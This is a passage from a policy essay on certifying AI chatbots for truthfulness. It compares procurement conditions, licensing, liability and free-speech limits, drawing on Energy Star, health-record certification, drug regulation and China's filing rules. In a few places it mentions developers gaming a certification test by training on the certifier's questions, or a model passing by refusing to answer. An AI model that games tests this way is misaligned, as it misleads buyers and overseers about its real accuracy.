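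The Pentagon then issued its own guidance on October 20. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that military buyers must comply with the White House rules but may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. The guidance includes three templates: a form for choosing which documents to demand, text for inviting bids, and text for the contract. Like M-26-04, it focuses on paperwork from the seller.

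There appears to be no public case of an agency suspending or dropping a model under these rules because it made false statements. The GSA clause had been in force for less than seven weeks by early December, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that nobody will enforce it. The government can act quickly. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that all federal agencies received orders to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. That dispute was reportedly about whether the military could use the company's model for "all lawful purposes", not about accuracy.

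### What contractors objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes objections from Palantir, Nvidia, Microsoft and others. Many of the objections were about responsibility for someone else's model. Palantir, whose software platforms can run models from several developers, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. A coalition of government contractors argued that its members could not guarantee the neutrality of a model they did not control. BSA, a software trade association, said implementing the unbiased AI principles was "infeasible".

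Some companies warned that they might have to sell to the government through channels other than GSA. A single purchasing agency can only be so demanding if suppliers can look for easier terms elsewhere. M-26-04 is harder to avoid because it covers the whole executive branch, but it requires less.

GSA made several concessions. The final clause no longer applies to AI that contractors use only internally, and its duties apply to subcontractors only if they handle government data. The main contractor must use its "best efforts" to vet those subcontractors. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the main contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

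The contractors are right that no reseller can guarantee that a model it didn't train will always be truthful or neutral, and neither can the developer. But this objection applies much less to a certificate. A carpenter who builds park benches can easily check that the timber has a sustainable-forestry certificate without managing the forest. Similarly, a reseller could supply the developer's certificate if it sold the model unaltered, and would need its own test only if it changed the product.

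### Writing a condition that requires certification

A buyer can borrow a good deal from the federal rules, but it has to replace the vague parts with numbers.

Certification should cover the finished product, including any instructions, search tools and documents added to the model. Whether a product needs it should depend on use. A chatbot that answers the public's tax questions for an agency needs a certificate, but the spelling checker in the agency's word processor doesn't. The final GSA clause similarly applies where the language model is a material feature of what the government is buying.

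The buyer should ask for a recent certificate from an independent body and confirm it with that body. Energy Star skipped this step for GAO's fake air cleaner. The test should cover the subjects the buyer's staff will ask about, because a good overall rate can hide a poor one in a single subject.

The threshold needs to account for chance in the test results. If the certifier allows up to 40 falsehoods in 10,000 claims, a model slightly over the limit of 4 per 1,000 could easily pass. A buyer that wanted 95% confidence that the true rate was within the limit would allow only 29 falsehoods. Model B would still pass about 98% of the time, but Model C would nearly always fail, although its true rate is within the limit. A hospital might accept excluding such models. For an office assistant, the looser rule would leave more suppliers to choose from.

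The remedy has to be one the buyer will use. An agency whose staff depend on a chatbot every day will hesitate to terminate the contract, and the supplier knows this. Suspension is quicker but causes the same disruption. A smaller penalty, such as a 10% price cut for each quarter in which the product exceeds the limit, would be easier to impose. Keeping a second certified supplier under contract would also make the threat of termination or suspension more believable. Under the GSA clause, a supplier that loses a $10 million order for cause could owe up to $2.5 million towards the cost of removing its system, which at least gives the agency less reason to tolerate a bad product.

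The duty to report changes is the hardest part to write because developers update hosted models so often. Under the GSA clause, a contractor must report a material change that degrades truthfulness within seven days of identifying it. Suppose 10,000 government employees each read 50 factual claims a day from Model C, and an update raises its rate of negligent falsehoods from 4 to 8 per 1,000 claims. The employees would read about 2,000 extra falsehoods a day, or 14,000 by the reporting deadline, even if the contractor noticed the change immediately. A contractor that never measures the model's error rate may not identify the change.

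The clause has a better provision for replacing models. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, explains that the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days if the new model is a major version, or 15 if it is a minor one. The government can then test both on the same questions. Zava notes that Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice before retiring one of its models on November 30, so a 30-day overlap doesn't seem unrealistic. The overlap is harder to secure through a reseller, because when another company controls the retirement date, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and do its best to arrange access.

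A certification condition could also require government users to stay on the certified version until the new one has passed. This would delay improvements as well as new errors. For urgent security fixes, the buyer could allow the update at once and require a retest within a few weeks.

### Whether public purchasing spreads a standard

In 1993, when Energy Star was a year old, President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers, monitors and printers that met its requirements. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 extended the duty to other products. An agency buying a product in a category Energy Star covers must now choose a certified model, or one that another federal programme has designated as efficient, unless no such product meets its needs or the savings would not cover the extra cost. These rules gave manufacturers a reason to join before the public knew the logo. But certification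 was also almost free and shoppers came to like the mark, so it is hard to tell how much of the programme's growth came from government purchasing.

Better evidence comes from buildings. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) compared Californian cities that adopted green standards for their own new buildings with similar cities that didn't. The policies didn't bind private developers, but private developers in cities with a policy made more use of LEED, a voluntary certificate for green buildings. More building professionals in those cities also gained LEED accreditation. Cities with a green policy may also have greener residents, so Simcoe and Toffel matched cities on their characteristics and used further statistical methods to separate that influence from the policy's effect.

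The likely mechanism is that architects and builders learned the standard to win city contracts and could then offer it cheaply to private clients. A government that required truthfulness certificates would similarly pay for the first testing laboratories, expert fact-checkers and sets of questions, which private buyers could then use at a lower price.

A government's certification requirement can benefit other customers more directly in AI than in construction. Making a city hall greener doesn't improve a private office block, whose owner has to pay for a separate certificate. But if an AI developer improves one model for everyone, its private customers benefit without doing anything. If it builds a separate version for the government, private customers may get only the indirect benefit of a cheaper test.

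### Certified health records

A government can tie the payments it makes to a product's buyers to certification, as the United States did in health care. No general law requires a hospital to use certified software for patient records. But under the HITECH Act of 2009, doctors and hospitals could get extra Medicare and Medicaid payments if they made "meaningful use" of certified record systems, and from 2015 Medicare paid less to many that did not. The incentive payments totalled more than $30 billion.

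Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017), in *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption*, compared hospitals that were eligible for the payments with hospitals that were not. The share of eligible hospitals with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and by 14.2 points a year afterward. Among ineligible hospitals, annual growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points, which could reflect a general trend or spillover from the eligible hospitals. Either way, payments tied to certified software had a large effect on what hospitals installed.

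The effect on quality is less certain, because a supplier could pass the test without building a good product. In 2017 the health records software company eClinicalWorks agreed to pay $155 million to settle a US Justice Department case alleging that it had typed the 16 drug codes needed for the certification test directly into its software. The product was supposed to retrieve any code from a complete database. The company denied wrongdoing. An AI developer could do much the same by training a model on the certifier's questions. A purchase condition can also carry serious penalties. Because public money depended on the certificate, the government could sue eClinicalWorks under the False Claims Act.

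The same certification programme later included a disclosure rule for AI, issued in December 2023. Certified record software that came with a predictive tool had to show users up to 31 pieces of information about the tool, including how the developer had trained it and tested its validity and fairness. People called this an AI "nutrition label", and like a food label, it set no minimum for quality. In December 2025 the health department proposed to remove the requirement, as part of a plan to cut more than half of the certification criteria.

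A government can add a requirement to an existing purchasing scheme fairly easily, and a later government can remove it just as easily. M-26-04 could lapse in 2027 without being repealed. A supplier that doubts a condition will last has less reason to improve its main product and more reason to build a temporary version. Longer contracts would help, because their terms would usually apply until they ended.

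### Insurers, hospitals and app stores

Private organisations can set similar conditions, and some have as much influence over their suppliers as a government. Visa and Mastercard require shops that take their cards to meet a common data security standard, although no US federal law imposes it on shops in general. Most shops comply because they can't afford to refuse cards.

An insurer could have this kind of influence over companies that use AI. In the earlier example, a company with 1,000 employees encountered about 50 negligent falsehoods a day from Model A and 800 from Model E. Suppose one in 10,000 leads to an insurance claim of $20,000. Over 250 working days, the insurer would expect to pay about $25,000 for a company using Model A and $400,000 for one using Model E, so it would have a strong reason to ask for a certificate or charge far more without one. But the insurer would need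 to know how often falsehoods lead to claims, and it will have little data on that in the first few years.

Hospitals have the expertise to judge medical answers and good reason to care whether they are accurate. The Texas hospitals that used Pieces Technologies' software, for example, could have made payment depend on an independent check of its advertised error rates. But a single hospital has little bargaining power over a large AI developer. US hospitals already buy many supplies through joint purchasing groups, and such a group could require one certificate on behalf of thousands of members. The group would need to make sure the requirement didn't count as a boycott under competition law.

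If every group used a different test, a developer would pay $250,000 for each one, and small developers would give up first. Private buyers therefore gain a lot from accepting the same certificate as the government. Zava recommends that they also copy the GSA clause's terms on testing and replacement models, but recognises that an ordinary company doesn't have GSA's bargaining power.

Of these gatekeepers, only app stores would protect people who never look at a label. If Apple or Google admitted only certified chatbots, a phone user would find Models A, B and C in the store but not D or E. The user could still open Model E in a web browser. Developers would also have good reason to distrust the arrangement, because Google sells its own chatbot and would be deciding which rivals could reach Android users through its store. An independent certifier would therefore have to run the test and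 hear the appeals.

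## Requiring certification before deployment: what product licensing shows

An app store that admits only certified chatbots protects only its own customers, whereas a deployment licence would apply the same rule to a whole country. Nobody could legally offer Models D and E, on the web or in a store, and users would be safe from them without having to notice a label. Governments already license doctors, drugs and aircraft, and economists have long argued about whether licensing works better than telling the public who or what passed a test.

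### Friedman's case against licensing

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman distinguished three levels of control over an occupation. Under registration, people must join an official list, but nobody can turn them away. Under certification, a government agency vouches for some people's skills, but everyone else may still do the work. In most US states at the time, for example, anybody could be an accountant, but only those who had passed an exam could call themselves certified public accountants. Under licensing, practising without permission is an offence. Friedman's certification is close to a protected claim, and his licensing is close to a deployment licence.

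Friedman thought certification addressed almost all the usual arguments for licensing. If patients can't tell good doctors from bad ones, he argued, they should be given the information. If they then go to an uncertified doctor "in full knowledge", that is their own business. He opposed licensing even in medicine, which he chose because it was the best case for licensing he could find.

He also expected producers to capture any such scheme. Barbers care much more than their customers about who may cut hair, so the barbers do the lobbying. In figures he quotes, 75% of US licensing boards consisted entirely of licence holders. Certification limits the damage because customers can switch to uncertified practitioners if the certified ones charge too much, whereas licensing removes that option.

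The only argument for licensing that Friedman took seriously was that it could prevent harm to third parties, as when an incompetent doctor starts an epidemic. AI falsehoods can also reach third parties, as when a student repeats one in class or a journalist prints it. But if a chatbot gives someone the wrong tax deadline, that person usually pays the fine.

The weakest part of his argument is the assumption that people have the information. Jin and colleagues' experiments suggest that many people infer too little from a failure to disclose, so someone who picks an uncertified Model E may not fully understand what they are choosing.

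### When a minimum standard helps

Akerlof's used-car market shows how a ban could help even the sellers. Quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, buyers value a car at one and a half times its quality, and nobody trades. Suppose a government bans the sale of the worst third of the cars, those with a quality below two thirds. At a price of 2, every remaining owner will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 1.33, and buyers will pay exactly 2 for it, so all the remaining cars can be sold.

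Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, showed that minimum standards can raise welfare in some such markets. He also found that an industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. In the car example, if the minimum rose from two thirds to 1, the price would rise to 2.25 and every owner who could still sell would gain 0.25, so they would presumably vote for the change. But a quarter of the previously legal cars would be off the market, and the total gains from trade would fall by about 16%.

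Later theory is less favourable to licensing. Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, changed Leland's assumptions about suppliers' costs and found that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable, so a "lemons" problem alone doesn't justify one. *Regulation of Charlatans in High Skill Professions* presents a model in which disclosure raises overall welfare but a minimum standard lowers it by reducing the supply of skilled work. According to a summary by Healthcare Economist, Leland himself acknowledged that certification would probably make some people better off than licensing would, and nobody worse off.

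In *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, Shapiro (1986) treats a licence as a rule that professionals must have a minimum amount of training. If clients can't observe training, the rule may raise total welfare by stopping professionals from skimping on it. If clients can observe it, licensing leaves some people worse off and nobody better off. Shapiro also finds that certification may lead professionals to overinvest in training just to impress clients. Licensing and certification both tend to help consumers who care a lot about quality at the expense of those who don't.

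Shapiro's reasoning favours a licence because users can't observe how carefully an AI developer trains a model. But a certifier can directly measure how often the model makes false statements. Once the certifier publishes that rate, the case for a licence rests mainly on protecting people who won't read it.

The best recent evidence on occupational licensing is mildly unfavourable. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) studied occupations that some US states license and others don't, and estimated that licensing reduces the value an occupation creates for workers and consumers by an average of 12%. Consumers did seem to think the licensed services were better, and their greater willingness to pay offset 80% of the increase in prices. The results were more favourable for occupations that most states license. We can therefore infer little from the estimate about surgeons, whom every state licenses, and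 more about borderline cases, which arguably include general-purpose chatbots.

### When banning the worse model pays

Suppose users can choose between a licensed model that makes 2 negligent falsehoods per 1,000 claims and costs 50, and an unlicensed model that makes 8 and is free. Low-stakes users, who ask about films and recipes, value a model at 100 minus 5 for each falsehood per 1,000 claims. High-stakes users, who ask about medicines and contracts, value it at 100 minus 20 for each.

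| User | Licensed model, after paying 50 | Free model | Effect of banning the free model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes | 40 | 60 | Loses 20 |
| High-stakes, but would have chosen the free model | 10 | −60 | Gains 70 |

If every high-stakes user would wrongly choose the free model, the ban produces a net benefit when these users make up more than about 22% of all users. Below that share, the small losses to many low-stakes users outweigh the large gains to a few high-stakes users.

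A label makes the ban harder to justify, because some high-stakes users will avoid a free model that lacks one. If a label alone corrects half of their mistakes, a ban adds an average of only 35 per high-stakes user, and is justified only if these users make up at least about 36% of all users. If the label corrects nine mistakes in ten, the required share rises to 74%. The choice between a label and a licence therefore depends on the share of mistakes a label corrects, which an experiment could estimate before legislators pass a law.

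The licensed developer might also raise its price once its free rival had gone. At a price of 60, each low-stakes user would lose 30 and each high-stakes user would gain only 60. Without a label, high-stakes users would then have to make up 33% of all users, instead of 22%, for the ban's gains to equal its losses. But if each user of the free model also did 10 worth of harm to other people by repeating its falsehoods, the threshold at the original price would fall from 22% to 11%.

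Requiring a licence only for high-stakes uses looks better than a general ban, because people asking about recipes could keep the free model if the rule covered only products sold for medical or legal advice. But people also ask general chatbots about medicines. The narrower rule would achieve little if they did so because the licensed medical product cost 50.

### What the 1962 drug rule cost

The US has required companies to submit evidence that new drugs are safe since 1938. The year before, a liquid medicine containing a toxic solvent had killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models, recounts that the manufacturer had tested the medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. In 1962 Congress added a requirement that drugs also work. This second requirement is the closest precedent for a truthfulness licence, because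 a company cannot sell a drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is satisfied that its claims about the drug are true.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new chemical formula in the US each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman estimated that without the 1962 drug law there would have been about 41 a year after 1962, using a model fitted to the earlier years and based on prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already on the market. The US also fell behind Britain, which had not passed the same law. It introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971.

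Peltzman estimated that most of the new drugs the law prevented would have been useful, and that its net cost to patients was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases. Seidman lists the main components of this estimate in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*. Patients saved roughly $100 million a year by buying fewer ineffective drugs, but lost $300 million to $400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million from weaker competition.

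The $100 million is the doubtful figure. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated advertising had sold useless drugs before 1962, doctors would have stopped prescribing them once they learned the truth. Demand for new drugs hardly fell in the four years after launch, so he concluded there had been little waste. But this inference holds only if doctors do learn the truth. Seidman points out that a doctor can't learn much from experience without large controlled experiments. At a Senate hearing in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson put a similar objection to Peltzman, citing a drug that doctors often prescribed although most experts thought they should hardly ever use it.

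The same objection is stronger for chatbots. Customers who don't notice Model D's falsehoods may keep renewing their subscriptions, and an economist who followed Peltzman's method would conclude from the renewals that the falsehoods did little harm.

The FDA disputed the other side of the calculation, saying that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed fairly stable for 22 years. Peltzman's model already accounted for the earlier decline. He replied that the label "important" was highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's list showed a statistically significant shift.

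The pharmacologist William Wardell compared individual drugs available in Britain and the US and concluded that the US had lost more than it had gained by being more cautious. The FDA found this harder to dismiss. It had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff told Seidman that one suspicious official had been able to block them. The agency later retracted its claim that Americans were not missing any valuable drugs. There is therefore good evidence that fewer new drugs were introduced and that delay did some harm, but Peltzman's estimate of the net cost is much less certain.

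An AI regulator would probably be overcautious for the same reason as the FDA. The FDA's commissioner complained that Congress had held countless hearings on drug approvals but none on a failure to approve a drug. Similarly, if a licensed chatbot recommended a fatal dose, the regulator would be in the news, but few people would notice if a better model arrived two months late. That delay could still do harm. Suppose Model C has a million users who each read 50 factual claims a day, and an update would cut its rate from 4 to 2 falsehoods per 1,000 claims. If the update were delayed by 60 days, those users would read about 6 million more falsehoods.

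The paperwork also grew, from 27 pages that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted to the FDA for a product in 1938 to about 72,000 pages that it submitted for an anaesthetic in 1968. Congress and the FDA have since created several faster routes to approval. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that more than half of the products approved between 1980 and 2022 used at least one special designation or faster pathway.

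### Devices that change after approval

Medical devices have an easier route to market than drugs. Since 1976, US companies have been able to sell many kinds of device without a clinical trial if they show the FDA that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That older device may itself have qualified by comparison with a still older one. The US version of a metal hip implant that DePuy recalled in 2010 qualified through a chain of such comparisons. Most AI tools for doctors have also reached the market by showing substantial equivalence.

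A similar rule would be risky for AI, though it would appeal to regulators because most new models are modified versions of old ones. Suppose a regulator approves any update that is no more than 10% worse than the version before it. A model that starts at 2 negligent falsehoods per 1,000 claims could exceed the limit of 4 after eight updates and reach 13 after twenty. With monthly updates, this would take less than two years. A test of 10,000 claims would not reveal the decline at each step, since it would typically find 20 falsehoods before the first update and 22 after it. The regulator should therefore compare each version with the fixed limit.

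The FDA's approach to updates is more useful. In 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. For AI software, the company describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one, and assesses the risks. It can then make those changes without seeking approval again, if it follows the plan.

Under a truthfulness licence, the plan could allow an update to go live once it had passed an automated test on new questions chosen by the certifier. The developer would send in the results the same day, and the certifier would do a full test with human fact-checkers once a year. Anything outside the plan, such as an entirely new model or a move into medical advice, would need a new licence. The plan would remove most of the delay for routine updates, but it would rely on the automated test. If a developer trained its models to pass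 that test, they could become less truthful for up to a year before the next full test.

*Certified Safe* goes much further, proposing to license the most capable AI models as the Federal Aviation Administration licenses types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model that used more than a set amount of computation. During training, the regulator would list its requirements and the developer would plan an experiment to prove that the model met each one. The regulator would allow deployment only after checking the results. Aviation's safety record makes it an impressive example to copy. US airlines had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year.

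The proposal is meant for large-scale dangers such as bioweapons, and parts of it would not suit truthfulness. A computation threshold makes sense if only the largest models are dangerous, but smaller models often know less and make more mistakes, so the rule could exempt the least truthful models. People in aviation also learn from failures because everyone notices a plane crash and investigators look for the cause, whereas most false answers go unnoticed and are never investigated.

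### The nearest rules for AI

China comes closest to licensing chatbots. It has no single AI law, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* explains, but the Interim Measures of 2023 require providers to file any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a company that develops, fine-tunes or runs its own model must file it, while one that builds an app directly on a filed model only has to register the app. By June 30, 2026, 988 services had completed filing and 598 apps or functions had registered. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot are among the filed services, according to China Daily, and launched apps must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

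Many providers have to file twice. A generative AI product needs one filing with the central authority for its algorithm and another with the provincial authority for the service, according to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). In Beijing, where companies had filed 216 large models by February 2026, the average time had fallen to two months, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (GMT8 Press, 2026). That is still a long time for a model that changes every few weeks.

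The filing relies on a test from a 2025 State Administration for Market Regulation standard, which sets a 90% pass rate. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, but only two of the 31 risks they look for concern false statements as such. One is "false and harmful information". The other, which applies to services such as medical and financial information, is content grossly at odds with common scientific knowledge or "mainstream perception", so a true but unpopular answer could fail.

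A 90% pass rate would also be a loose limit for truthfulness. Suppose each answer contained ten factual claims and one falsehood was enough to fail it. Model D would pass the test, because only about 8% of its answers would fail. Model E would not, because 15% of its answers would fail. Leland's theory covers industries that set their own rules, and Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek all helped to draft this standard, but 90% doesn't look like a figure designed to keep newcomers out.

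The Chinese test requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, but no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer. The second limit is worth copying, because a truthfulness licence would need a similar one to stop a model from passing by refusing to answer. The standard is weaker on updates, because the provider needs a process for reassessing the model after an important update but can do this in-house.

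According to Latham & Watkins, China now also requires providers of AI products that imitate human interaction to submit a safety assessment before launch. They must submit another when a product reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the developer must state in the instructions. The Act doesn't give a figure. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, developers assess their own compliance, although some biometric systems and products such as medical devices may need an outside assessor. An ordinary chatbot isn't a high-risk system, so the requirement doesn't cover most of what people ask AI. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and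 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and an October analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. The government's concern is security, so a model with Model E's rate of falsehoods would pass such a review if it posed no security risk.

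None of these three governments requires a chatbot's measured rate of false claims to be below a set limit before launch. A government that tried to require this would also have to deal with legal objections to prior restraint and models that anyone can download.

### Who a licence would keep out

Mandatory licensing could hurt small developers most. If every new version needed a full test costing $250,000, a developer that released one each month would spend $3 million a year on testing, or $3 per customer for a company with a million customers and $300 per customer for one with 10,000. Under a voluntary label, the smaller company could skip the test and stay in business.

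One of the organisations that raised this objection with NTIA warned of a "regulatory moat" around large companies. Another pointed out that a licence could delay the correction of errors in products already on sale. OpenAI supported licensing for the most capable future models. This fits Friedman's view that established producers seek licensing, but a company can also support a rule because it thinks the danger is real.

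Drug regulation gives some support to the objection. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that tighter rules had been a major cause of the higher costs and risks of developing drugs, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies. Other changes in the industry may have contributed to this.

A well-designed licence could avoid much of the cost. With an approved change plan, the small developer would need one full test a year instead of twelve, which would cut the cost per customer from $300 to $25, plus the cheaper automated tests. A public body could pay for the rest. The law could also exempt services with few users until they grew, as China does with the second safety assessment for human-like products. This exemption would leave a small number of people using untested models.

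Companies that build on someone else's model could go through a lighter procedure, like China's registration for apps. That would suit an app that passes on a licensed model's answers unchanged, but it would be too lenient for a customised product like the travel agency's chatbot.

China's 988 filings show that many services can launch under a compulsory pre-launch procedure, but not how many developers gave up or how many services would have launched without it. The test it requires is also probably cheaper than checking thousands of factual claims.

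A licence is meant to keep some products off the market. If Model E's developer can't get below 16 falsehoods per 1,000 claims, the law is working as intended when it excludes the model. Licensing does harm when it also excludes a small developer whose model is as good as Model B but who can't afford to prove it.

### Making developers pay for harm instead

A government could let developers release what they like and make them pay for any harm that results. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations that determine whether this approach is better than safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for all the harm, whether they might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

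A developer usually knows more about its model than a regulator does, which favours liability for AI falsehoods over certification. The case for liability is weaker for start-ups, which could not pay most claims, than for large companies, which could. Liability would probably also be less expensive to run, because courts act only when somebody complains, whereas a regulator has to test every model.

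But most people harmed by a false answer will never sue. They may not realise it was false, or may have lost too little to hire a lawyer. In the earlier example, Model D's developer could spend 10 per sale to cut the model's rate from 8 to 4, which would save its users 20. Liability would give the developer a financial reason to do so only if it expected to pay for at least half of the harm. If one harmed user in a hundred sued and won, the improvement would save the developer 0.20 in damages.

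Recent court cases show how hard it can be to win a lawsuit over a chatbot's false information. *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (Cai) describes a Chinese student whose chatbot gave false information about a university campus, insisted it was right, and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the student's claim. It held that an AI system is not a legal person and that its promise did not bind the provider. The provider would be liable only if it was at fault, and it had given warnings and taken steps against hallucinations. The student also had not shown actual harm.

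In the US, ChatGPT gave a journalist the false information that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in 2025. The journalist had not believed the claim, and Walters had not shown that it harmed him. Cai nevertheless thinks courts in China, Germany and the US increasingly hold providers responsible for managing the risk of hallucinations.

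If courts ask whether a provider took reasonable care, a measured error rate would be better evidence than a warning at the bottom of the screen. A developer whose model produced four times as many negligent falsehoods as comparable products would have to explain the difference.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell propose a broader duty in *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024). They worry about "careless speech", meaning confident answers with subtle errors, missing context or no sign of uncertainty. The harm builds up gradually across society, so individual lawsuits address it poorly. They find that existing European law imposes only limited duties of truth on developers, and suggest a new one for providers of both specialised and general-purpose language models. This duty would not require approval before launch, but someone would still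 have to decide how many errors are acceptable.

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using both regulation and liability is generally best, because regulators don't know enough about each risk and people who cause harm don't expect to pay for all of it. For this to work, a licence must not protect its holder from being sued. If meeting the limit of 4 gave complete protection, Model C's developer would have no legal reason to fix an error it already knew about.

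## Checking each option against free speech law and political control

A truthfulness licence would let a public body judge what is true and keep products off the market. A voluntary label also requires someone to judge what is true, but products can be sold without it. The legal risk therefore rises roughly with the degree of obligation, as does the damage politicians could do if they took control of the test.

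In the United States, most of the legal risk comes from the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The amendment restricts only the government, so it doesn't stop a private insurer or app store from requiring whichever certificate it chooses.

### Whether a chatbot's answers count as speech

A government could regulate chatbots much more freely if their answers weren't speech, but US courts haven't settled whether they are. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy sued a chatbot company after his suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims and, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), compared its chatbots to characters in video games. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*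 quotes her as "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that early stage.

*The Listener's First Amendment* explains that Conway let the company rely on its users' First Amendment rights, and that she treated the app as a product for some claims without holding that it was one. She did not rule that chatbots have no protection. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

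Other courts have leaned towards protecting AI output as speech. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* contrasts *Garcia* with a Georgia state court ruling that suggested chatbot output could be expressive speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down California's ban on deceptive AI-generated election content (The Washington Times, 2025). But people make and post such content, so the ruling is weaker evidence of how courts would treat answers that a chatbot writes by itself.

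*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), written by those two groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, makes a detailed case that free speech law protects chatbot answers. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that social media platforms express themselves when they choose which posts to show. AI developers similarly choose what a model learns from and how it should behave. The comparison is weaker for a plain mistake, because nobody at the company chose to give a user the wrong drug dose. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett questioned whether a platform that leaves such choices to an AI tool is still expressing anything. But the groups point out that users have their own right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it. A legislator should probably assume that the courts will give chatbot answers at least some protection.

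### Labels and reserved words

The government can't ban a false statement merely because it is false. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, lied at a public meeting about holding the Medal of Honor, which was a federal crime. The Supreme Court struck down the law he had broken in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). The government may still punish fraud, perjury and defamation, but these generally require more than a falsehood, such as intent to deceive or damage to someone's reputation.

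This is a problem for the standard Evans and colleagues propose. They judge a negligent falsehood by what the system said, not by its effects, because harm is hard to trace. That makes the standard practical for a certifier but a weak legal basis for punishing anyone in the US.

A voluntary label avoids the problem because it punishes nobody. The main opinion in *Alvarez* suggested that the government could publish a database of medal winners instead of prosecuting liars. A public list of certified models would work much the same way.

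A protected claim restricts advertising, which has less protection than other speech. Misleading advertising has no protection, but a legislature can't make a word misleading just by redefining it. Florida stopped a small dairy from calling its skim milk "skim milk" because the dairy hadn't added vitamin A. In *Ocheesee Creamery v. Putnam* (2017), a federal appeals court ruled for the dairy, whose milk was skim milk in the ordinary sense.

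The developer of an uncertified Model B could make the same argument about the word "truthful", since its model makes only 2 negligent falsehoods per 1,000 claims. Its case would be even stronger if the law stopped it from advertising that figure. Reserving the phrase "certified truthful" would be much safer legally, because anyone who used it without a certificate would be lying. Letting any developer advertise a rate from the official test would also be safer, but both changes would weaken the protection that makes a reserved word valuable.

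### Publishing a score

Mandatory disclosure makes a developer say something it would rather not. The leading case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information. To prevent deception, a government can generally make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services, if the requirement isn't too burdensome.

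In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against two California disclosure rules for pregnancy centres. Licensed centres, many of which opposed abortion, had to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Court refused to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test to this notice because it described the state's services, not the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. It rejected the notice for unlicensed centres partly because an advertisement might have needed a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages.

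A falsehood rate describes the developer's own product. Whether it is uncontroversial depends on the questions used to measure it. A score based on drug doses and tax deadlines would probably count as uncontroversial, but one that also covered gender identity would invite a legal challenge. A single line on a subscription page would be easier to defend than a warning beside every answer.

One recent court decision is encouraging for disclosure. California requires developers to publish information about their training data, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), the court declined to block the law, and xAI's appeal was pending in April 2026. The ruling isn't final, and describing training data takes less judgement than scoring truthfulness.

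### Buying only certified models

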